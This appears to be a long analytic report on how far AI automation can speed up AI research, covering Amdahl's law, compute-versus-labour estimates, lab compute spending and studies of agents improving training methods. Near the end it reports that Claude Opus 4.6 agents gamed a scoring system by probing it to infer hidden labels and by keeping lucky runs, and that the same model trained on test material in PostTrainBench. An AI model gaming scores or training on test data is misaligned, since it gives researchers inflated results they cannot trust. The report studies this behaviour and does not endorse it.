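Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel (Amdahl 1967). About 40% of the instructions a computer ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to need to run one after another. Special-purpose design might halve that share, but he doubted it could reduce it by a factor of three. Housekeeping would therefore limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many processors shared the remaining work.

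The general rule, now known as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take. Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, *N* is how many times faster it gets (in Gustafson's case, the number of processors), and *s* is the share of the original time spent on everything else. As *N* grows, the overall speed-up approaches a limit of 1/*s*.

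Suppose a paradigm takes 30 months to get from idea to adoption, as RLVR did. Suppose also that engineering takes 12 of those months, training and experiment runs take 10, and choosing what to try and persuading others to back it take 8.

| Speed of engineering | Months of engineering | Months of everything else | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 | 18 | 30 | 1× |
| 2× | 6 | 18 | 24 | 1.25× |
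| 5× | 2.4 | 18 | 20.4 | 1.47× |
| 10× | 1.2 | 18 | 19.2 | 1.56× |
| Instant | 0 | 18 | 18 | 1.67× |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of engineering saves six months, but going from five times faster to instant saves only another 2.4 months. The real saving could be smaller, because people often write code while a run is in progress, and writing code faster when nobody is waiting for it doesn't finish the project sooner.

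The eight months of choosing and persuading may be especially hard to shorten. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes a researcher who has an insight and then spends months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. He expects people to keep allocating computing power through bureaucracy and office politics as long as it is scarce, and he thinks that process will be much harder to automate than coding.

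### Finding mistakes sooner

The 18-month minimum applies only if AI leaves the other parts of the project unchanged. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that AI can speed up research even while it is bad at research itself, by shortening the time between having an idea and learning whether it works.

Writing code faster is one way to shorten the wait. AI can also check code for bugs and suspicious logic, spot anomalies in the data, fix small problems that stop a run from starting, and watch experiments and alert researchers when something looks wrong. Paleka thinks laboratories can train models to do these things without new advances in machine learning. It's easy to collect many examples with clear scores, and laboratories can also record what their own researchers type. Research taste is much harder to train, because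 the evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea.

In the 30-month example, suppose three of the ten months of runs are wasted on experiments that a mistake has already spoiled, and an agent catches every such mistake at the start. If engineering is also five times faster, the project takes 17.4 months, less than it would with instant engineering alone. Early work on RLHF did lose time this way, because Ziegler and colleagues sometimes discovered bad labels only after training had finished.

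Paleka concludes that tests of how well AI does research by itself, including extrapolations from METR's time horizons, are a poor guide to how fast a laboratory is speeding up. The case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* fit his distinction between checkable tasks and research as a whole. But Paleka's title goes too far. If AI can't choose good directions, the eight months spent choosing a direction and persuading people remain, and even a project with perfect code and no failed runs takes 15 months.

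### More directions at once

Amdahl's law describes the speedup of a project whose idea already exists. Ball's hypothetical lab also has to find the idea. It assigns 200 of its 1,000 staff to that search, and the other 800 refine the current paradigm.

To get the 800, Ball starts with a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a single laboratory improves its efficiency by about 400% a year. Ball takes this to mean that the same computing power yields a model four times better. He then considers several possible outcomes once AI joins the search. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which assumes that each gain multiplies the one before.

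| What happens to the 800's search | Efficiency gain per year | Time needed for a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| People work without AI | 400% (4×) | 12 months |
| Gains grow in proportion to ten times as many researchers | 4,000% (40×) | 4.5 months |
| AI doubles the yearly gain | 800% (8×) | 8 months |
| AI adds a fifth to the yearly gain | 480% (4.8×) | 10.6 months |

Even in the most extreme case, the laboratory progresses less than three times as fast as before. Ball thinks that case is unlikely, because people may already have been finding most of the worthwhile gains. In his most pessimistic scenario, AI only finds sooner what people would have found anyway.

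Cunningham and colleagues explain how such gains can run out. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. AI may also improve only one of two processes that a model needs. If each uses half the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" because progress is fast at first, then stalls until the other process improves too.

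Ball expects the 200 who look for new paradigms to test ideas much faster, but gives no numbers. Suppose they now test 400 ideas a year and one in 1,000 becomes a new paradigm. The laboratory can then expect 0.4 new paradigms a year, or an average wait of 2.5 years. Suppose also that each extra idea they test because of automation is half as likely to succeed, since they were already testing their best ones.

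| Directions tested per year | New paradigms expected per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 600, with the 200 extra ideas half as good | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 1,200, with the 800 extra ideas half as good | 0.8 | 1.25 years |
| 1,200, all equally good | 1.2 | 10 months |

Tripling the number of tests therefore halves the wait, and running half as many again cuts it by only a fifth.

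The extra ideas could easily be worse than that. Ball gives the example of robots that do physical labour, which may need data on human perception that automated researchers can't collect. Until someone gathers the data, testing hundreds of variants of such an idea would add nothing. Computing power may also limit the number of tests, so that testing a weak idea means not testing a better one. This is why Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a digital researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than the best human's.

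### Why the two calculations give different answers

The 30-month example is about how long one project takes, while the search example is about how many ideas a laboratory can try in a year. A laboratory can try more ideas without finishing any one of them much sooner, because people can work on another project during the ten months of runs if the laboratory has enough computing power for both.

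The project in the first example needs 20 months of human work, 12 on engineering and 8 on choosing and persuading. If engineering were five times faster, it would need 10.4 months. The same staff could therefore handle 1.92 times as many projects, although each would finish only 1.47 times as fast.

If the 200 researchers divided their time the same way, they could test about 770 directions a year instead of 400. If the extra ideas were half as good, the average wait would be 1.7 years. Even if engineering were instant, each project would take eight months of human work, so the researchers could run only 2.5 times as many tests. Tripling the tests, as in the more hopeful case above, would require AI to take over some of the choosing too, or the laboratory to hire more people.

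Faster development and testing more directions also affect later paradigms differently. Suppose a good idea turns up every 30 months and takes another 30 to develop. If development falls to 20.4 months, the next paradigm and every one after it arrive 9.6 months early. Only the first gap gets shorter, and later paradigms are still 30 months apart. Testing more directions makes good ideas turn up more often, so it shortens all the later gaps.

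This changes if people can't look for the next paradigm until the last one is in use. RLVR, for example, worked well only once there were strong pretrained models to start from. In that case, search and development add up to 60 months, and making engineering five times faster would shorten every gap between paradigms by 19 months, to about 41.

### What if the amount of work isn't fixed?

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but people with better tools often take on a bigger one. Gustafson made this objection after he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a computer with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to run one step at a time. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 110 to 200 times, but the team reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times.

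They got these results by making the problems larger. A scientist with a more powerful computer usually runs a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the extra detail adds mostly parallel work. Gustafson therefore suggested asking how long an ordinary computer would need for the larger problem:

scaled speed-up = *s* + *p* × *N*

In this version, *s* and *p* are shares of the time on the faster machine. If a laboratory still works for 30 months and spends 12 of them on engineering, which is now five times faster, it gets 60 months' worth of engineering done. With the other 18 months, that makes 78 months' worth of work, 2.6 times as much as before.

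Anthropic's engineers have likewise used AI to produce far more code. But more code doesn't by itself shorten the 30-month project in this example. The extra engineering brings the paradigm sooner only if it reduces other work, for instance by letting small experiments rule out designs that would have failed in large, expensive ones. Otherwise the laboratory may get a better version of the paradigm on the same date.

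A laboratory can also redirect its spending after automation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones considers machines that become infinitely good at tasks that take up a third of a research budget. If spending on the other tasks stays the same, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5×. But the laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on the automated third, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the rest. Multiplying the two gains gives a total speed-up of 2.25×.

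If engineering took up 40% of a laboratory's research budget, the same calculation would give a 2.8× speedup for instant engineering instead of 1.67×. This is the most favourable version because it assumes that money can speed up all the remaining work, including steps like project approval, which might not take half the time with twice as many managers.

Jones's formula also depends on how badly a slow task holds back the rest. For the typical field, he relies on earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which suggest that the parts of research combine roughly as Amdahl's law describes. Those estimates came from differences between people on research teams, not between machines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Jones, an economist, also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a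 lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast.

### Could better choices make up for slow work?

People may also do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. Economists describe this with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

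Suppose researchers spend half their time building and half choosing what to build, and a direction's chance of success depends on the quality of the building multiplied by the quality of the choice. If agents take over the building and do it equally well, researchers have twice as much time for choosing. If the quality of their choices rises with the square root of the time spent on them, doubling that time improves it by 41%. In the search example, the average wait would fall from 2.5 years to about 1.8 with no extra tests. But if the agents' work is 30% worse than the researchers' own, the gain disappears.

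*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, uses similar reasoning about AI itself. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 post by snewman, quotes the forecast's reply to the objection that Amdahl's law limits the speedup. In the reply's example, an AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2×, but progress can more than double if the chosen experiments are much better.

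snewman answers that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only long after it can carry them out. He also thinks AI research involves too many different activities for a gain in one to make up for slowness in all the others. He later said in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that he had misunderstood what the forecast meant by a "superhuman AI researcher". In the discussion of his first post, another commenter had explained that such a system would probably have to match the best people at nearly every part of the job. That would remove most of the bottlenecks, though snewman still found the forecast's highest speed-ups hard to believe.

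The forecast's earlier milestone, a "superhuman coder", is closer to automated engineering. It can do all the coding in AI research but doesn't choose the experiments, and it is forecast to make progress five times as fast. As Lambert points out in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the forecast's speed-ups cover the time needed to train models as well as to write the code. By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could give a fivefold speed-up only if coding took at least 80% of the original time. If coding takes 40%, as in the example above, making it instant gives a 1.67× speed-up, so the rest of the forecast's gain would have to come from better experiments or fewer wasted ones.

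The O-ring argument also assumes that people move their effort to the tasks that machines leave them. The open-source developers who got Copilot for free did roughly the opposite. Researchers might also make worse choices if they stopped writing code, since some say that writing it themselves helps them understand a new idea.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models this kind of learning. In the model, automating the first few of a group of closely related tasks has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because workers no longer need the practice.

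The time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose AI can do three steps that each take a person a day, and someone has to spend half a day checking its work whenever AI hands it back. AI saves two and a half days if the three steps are consecutive, but only a day and a half if human steps separate them, because its work then needs three checks instead of one.

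Writing code, launching a run and monitoring it happen in sequence, so they suit a chain of automated steps. The chain breaks if a person has to look at the early results and decide whether to continue. In the model, letting AI make such a decision can be worthwhile even when a person would make it better, because the chain stays unbroken. But an AI that judges ideas poorly may abandon a good one.

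## Does computing power for experiments set the pace?

A shortage of computing power probably delays proof that a new paradigm works more than it stops people from trying it. The first experiments behind several big ideas would cost very little to repeat today, but some methods look useless until someone tries them on a large model. The first attempt to measure whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power produced two opposite results.

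The calculations about faster engineering mostly assumed that a laboratory could run every experiment its staff had time to prepare. The usual objection is that laboratories already keep all their chips busy. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers prepare 100. If agents help them prepare 200, the laboratory still finishes only 100 a week, and after ten weeks 1,000 experiments are waiting. Some sceptics add that if a lack of engineers were the problem, these rich companies would have hired more. That argument is weaker, because no company could hire good engineers who work day and night at several times human speed.

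Running agents also takes computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham et al.). OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but if it was 0.1%, the models now use 10% of its research compute.

### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and another $1.8 billion on serving users. The estimates are based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released.

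*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public.

| Company and period | Computing costs for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

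Companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern better than Z.ai, but even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of the money on something other than final runs. Evidently, a company that knows a method works still has to find out how to make it work. Experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of the spending shown in the table, because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

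More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that in 2025 the company used about half of it for R&D and half to serve customers. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so experiments may have taken an even larger share than in 2024.

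*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least 66% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has, so running an extra experiment may reduce its sales. It also links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a laboratory whose agents suddenly prepare far more experiments can't expect to have the chips for them within a month.

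### Substitutes and complements

Waiting for chips matters less if people can do good research with fewer experiments. Labour and experimental compute are substitutes if careful thought can replace many experiments, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like drivers and lorries.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is the percentage by which a company that keeps costs as low as possible changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A value above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. A simple production function gives the two inputs equal weight:

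research output = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. If *σ* is 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times the output. This is Amdahl's formula for a job in which half the work can't be sped up. If *σ* is 2, the same increase in labour gives (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or about 4.3 times the output.

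| Labour, with compute unchanged | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 1 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | never more than 2× | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the labour has nearly the same effect in every column, so a laboratory that has only doubled its staff would learn little from that about what ten times the labour could do.

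The table also holds compute fixed, whereas real laboratories keep adding it. If experimental compute grows fourfold, with *σ* at 0.5, output rises 1.6 times without extra labour and 5.7 times with ten times the labour. Automation then multiplies output by about 3.6, compared with 1.8 when compute is fixed, because labour is scarcer relative to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grow two- to threefold a year, which is slower than OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown. So even if labour and compute are complements, automation could help a good deal while laboratories keep adding chips this fast. It would help less if each useful experiment also kept getting bigger.

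### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from how much AI companies increased their compute per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 observations, each covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job listings, and the price of computing from the cost of renting chips.

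When they counted raw compute, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, meaning that each 1% fall in the relative price of computing was associated with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. With this estimate, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output in the equal-weight example.

Raw compute may be the wrong thing to count, because researchers need larger experiments as leading models grow. In their other calculation, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments of nearly the size of a leading model a company could run. They estimated *σ* at −0.10, which is below the range their model allows but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, ten times the labour would add nothing without more of these experiments.

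The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If each operation becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model needs 100 times as many, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. When a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing, it looks like it is switching to a cheaper input if we count operations, but paying ever more for something it can't replace if we count frontier-sized experiments.

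Both calculations use a very rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year, multiplying it by the compute used to train released models. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies that everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs did. A constant error, even a large one, wouldn't change their estimate of *σ*, but a ratio that drifted over the years would. The assumption matters most when they count frontier-sized experiments, because a fixed ratio holds the number of such experiments constant. They warn that this estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

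The estimate based on raw compute is not very stable either. Using only the years from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49. Calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is just on the complements side of 1 but too close to distinguish from 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would show which input they value more but would be a poor guide to *σ*, because few managers could estimate progress precisely enough. In the equal-weight example, doubling the labour gives 1.33 times the output when the inputs are complements and 1.46 times when they are substitutes.

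### What past ideas cost to develop

Published research also gives evidence of how much computing power new ideas need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the computation used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware they ran on.

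About half of the 36 improvements could have been made with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half could have been made on eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that laboratories have used widely since 2023. Nine took negligible computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, needed almost 600 times the hardware capacity of the original transformer work.

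Among the improvements that did need substantial computation, the computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers spent more money on each improvement. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, that would cost about $1.6 million, a small sum for a laboratory that spends billions on experiments.

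Laboratories spend heavily on work that Barnett's figures leave out. He counts only the experiments that researchers published with a successful idea, which excludes failed experiments, most of the later work to check an idea at scale, and the earlier research it built on. He also omits closed laboratories, which tend to run the largest experiments, and RLHF and RLVR, because he studied only pretraining. His figures therefore show that a successful idea can take little computing power to demonstrate once someone has it, but they show little about how much it takes to find one, including the failed attempts.

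### Do new paradigms need larger experiments?

All the training runs in the original transformer paper were done on a machine with eight chips. Barnett estimates that they took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in total. One H100 at 35% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 32 hours, for less than $100. Pretraining GPT-3 took almost 8,000 times as many operations.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues that research needs some computing power but not the largest computers of the day. He cites AlexNet, an early breakthrough that needed only two graphics chips. In an earlier remark, however, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The two views are compatible if an experiment can be big for its time but small by later standards, as AlexNet was.

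RLHF also took little computation at first, when it was tried on simulated robots and then on a version of GPT-2. Even the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took only about 130 times as much computation as the transformer paper's experiments. That figure excludes pretraining the model it started from, which took far more.

RLVR needed more compute than the transformer did. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained o1 and its close relatives with between 1% and 30% of the compute used for their base models. Even 1% of Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4o is 2,500 times the transformer paper's total. This exaggerates how much the compute needed to come up with a new idea has grown, because it compares a finished product with a first demonstration. Zelikman and colleagues had already shown RLVR's basic method on a much smaller model.

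A small test can also make a good idea look bad. A laboratory that tested every idea on GPT-2, which was too weak for Zelikman and colleagues' method, would have rejected RLVR however many times it repeated the test. The transformer is a milder case, because its advantage over older networks grew with scale but was already visible in small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and *C* is capability:

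*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100. Improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles *T* to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because some of the unused improvement in *A* now takes effect. In such a world, automated researchers could find excellent methods that nobody could use or even check until larger training runs became affordable.

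But laboratories may have found so many methods that help at large scale because they were scaling up. Their budgets grew every year, so they had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with fixed computing power might search in a different direction and find methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. That could produce a new paradigm, but perhaps not the one a laboratory with more chips would have found.

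### Getting more from the same chips

Choosing better experiments is the most direct way to substitute labour for compute. If researchers learn something useful from one experiment in ten, raising that to two in ten is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Whitfill and Wu mention careful design and selection of experiments as reasons *σ* might be above 1.

Small experiments that predict large ones would help even more. If researchers can trust runs that use a thousandth of the compute, they can do 1,000 experiments with the compute for one full-sized run. They already do this when they fit curves to the losses of small models and extend them to larger ones. The method can mislead, as it did with the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data that Chinchilla replaced. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves their estimate of *σ* unchanged.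 Automation would loosen the compute limit by making small tests more reliable than they are now.

Laboratories also waste computing power. Denain and Wu say that chips stand idle between experiments, while people debug, and after jobs fail. If agents raised average chip use in experiments from a hypothetical 15% of peak speed to 30%, the laboratory could do twice as much computation without buying more chips. Agents can also stop an unpromising run early, which Barnett expects researchers to do more often when computing power is scarce. Such savings run out once the chips are busy with useful work.

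More efficient training programs are less certain to help. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but laboratories also use them to train better models, so a test that has to match a leading model may take as large a share of a laboratory's computing power as before. For this reason, efficiency gains do not raise the number of frontier-sized experiments in Whitfill and Wu's count.

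The hardest part of finding a new paradigm may be choosing which small-test results to follow up with a large trial. Suppose a laboratory has 8,400 units of experimental compute a year, a small test takes one unit and a large trial takes 400. It can run 400 small tests and 20 large trials. If automation triples the small tests to 1,200, the laboratory still has enough compute for 18 large trials. It gains a lot if the small tests show which 18 ideas to pick. If the results don't help it choose, it has more candidates than before and a slightly lower chance of finding the right one.

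## Can AI systems find new training methods themselves?

AI systems can already improve a training method when people give them the problem and a way to score the answer, and on a few such problems they have beaten the human results they were compared with. No published system has chosen its own problem, decided what would count as success, and changed how laboratories train their leading models. In a test of only two open questions, with no score to raise, agents did the engineering well but the research badly.

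### Raising a fixed score

Early in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent work overnight to improve how a small language model is trained. Garry's List describes its three main files. The first stays fixed, the agent edits the second, which contains the training code, and a person writes the third, a page of plain-text advice on how to do research. The agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, keeps the change only if the score improves, and starts again. At twelve runs an hour, it makes almost 100 attempts in eight hours.

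In *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), Bansal reports that agents working on Karpathy's related project nanochat made 110 changes to the code in 12 hours and lowered the model's prediction loss without slowing its training. The agents carried out the cycle of small fixes that Jack Clark describes, with no person in the loop. But the rules of autoresearch limit what it can find. The agent judges each change after five minutes, so it discards any that helps only in a long run. And a program that judges every change by prediction loss would have rejected both RLHF and RLVR.

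*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the test that Clark cites, gave agents much more freedom. Each agent has ten hours on a single H100 chip to train one small model for one benchmark. It gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the web and use any training method. It may not train on the test questions or submit a model that someone else has tuned. The 28 tasks pair each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to health advice.

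*TrainExplorer* (November 2026), from Alibaba and several Chinese universities, reports the most recent scores. The versions of the models that their developers released score 51.1. The last column below gives the share of the gap between the untrained models' score and 51.1 that each agent closed.

| Who or what did the training | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained models) | 7.5 | 0% |
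| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Nobody, but the models see a few worked examples before each question | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 with a planning stage and a library of papers | 39.0 | 72% |

The third row shows that a quarter of the gap can be closed without training. Untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and a few examples fix that. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily and to find the rest much harder. Agents have since passed 30, but their results vary widely between benchmarks. The system in the last row beat the developers' own models at calling software functions, with 92% against 85%. On competition mathematics, where RLVR has helped frontier models so much, it scored 11% against the developers' 29%. The comparison also favors the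 agents, because they tuned each model for a single benchmark while the developers needed theirs to be good at everything.

Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, training a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning, as in DeepSeek's published recipe. The agents put their effort into data and settings rather than new training methods, and some wrote ten versions of the same training script.

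*TrainExplorer* calls this habit "strategy lock-in" and tries to break it. Before training starts, a planning agent reads from a library of more than 300 papers and lists several methods that might suit the task. The other agents then change one part of the training at a time, so they can tell which change affected the score. The system switched strategy 37.5% of the time and scored 39.0, compared with 9.5% and 31.7 for the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code. In a separate test on the smallest model, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5.

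So the agents improved partly because someone had chosen papers for them to read. If Jack Morris is right that the next breakthrough will revive something already known, an agent that searches old papers could be very useful. But this library would be a poor place to look for neglected ideas, because its makers chose the papers by citation counts and the prestige of the journal or conference.

### Searching for a learning rule

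Reinforcement learning needs a rule that turns rewards into changes in a network's weights. People have traditionally written these rules as equations. DeepSeek's rule, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. In work published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, a computer found the rule instead.

Their method has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a large population of agents learn to play games, each in its own environment. A second network, the meta-network, looks at an agent's predictions and rewards and supplies the loss that the agent then tries to reduce. All the agents share this meta-network. In the outer loop, the system measures how well the agents are doing and works out how to adjust the meta-network so that they would have learned better. In simplified form:

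inner loop: *θ* ← *θ* − *a*∇<sub>*θ*</sub>*L*<sub>*η*</sub>(*θ*)

outer loop: *η* ← *η* + *b*∇<sub>*η*</sub>*J*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is an agent's weights and *η* is the meta-network's weights. *L<sub>η</sub>* is the loss that the meta-network supplies, *J* is how much reward the agents earn after learning, and *a* and *b* set the size of each step. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first instructions are useless, but after many rounds it becomes a working learning rule.

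The team found one rule using 57 Atari games and applied it unchanged to two collections of games not used to find it. They then added those collections to the training set, found a second rule, and tested both rules on three further games. On the benchmarks they report, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing rules. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search. The team did not specify what the agents should predict, and some agents learned to predict large upcoming rewards and how varied their own future choices would be. Five years earlier, a forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), reported a rule learned on toy tasks that achieved only "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

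This is the clearest case of a machine finding a general training method that people had not designed. But people chose the games, the rewards, the information the meta-network receives and the procedure for improving it. The search could change how an agent learned from a reward, but not where the reward came from. RLHF and RLVR both gave language models new sources of reward and used fairly ordinary learning rules. A better learning rule for language models would therefore probably be a refinement of RLVR, perhaps a very valuable one.

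Repeating the search on language models would also take a lot of compute, because each adjustment in the outer loop requires training many agents, and training even one large language model by reinforcement learning is compute-intensive. A laboratory could search with small models and use the resulting rule on large ones, as the DeepMind team did with game-playing agents, if the small models are good enough to learn anything from their rewards.

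### Proposing ideas for a set problem

In the next two studies, people again chose the problem and the score, but language models proposed the ideas in words and then tested them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on an open problem in AI safety at Anthropic. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, the team asked how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, some of which are wrong. They measured success like this:

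performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

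The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents were free to invent their own and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they trained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score best. They also worked out some of the hidden correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching them led the agents to find new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in PostTrainBench, where an automatic judge flagged it 12 times in 84 runs, mostly for training on test material.

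However, some of the gain was real. The team tested the best idea on new mathematics and coding datasets, changing only its settings, and it worked on both. A second idea worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

The team also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They used a simpler idea that had scored 0.78, rather than the one that scored 0.97. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that with the strong model's own guess, and retrains on the corrected labels. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its guess was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence about how often such ideas transfer, but it leaves the study with no example of an idea that improved a production model.

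People also helped with the ideas by giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction to start from, because without this the agents soon converged on a few directions. Ideas that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed. The team attributes this to the small models used in the experiments, much as GPT-2 was too weak for an early form of RLVR.

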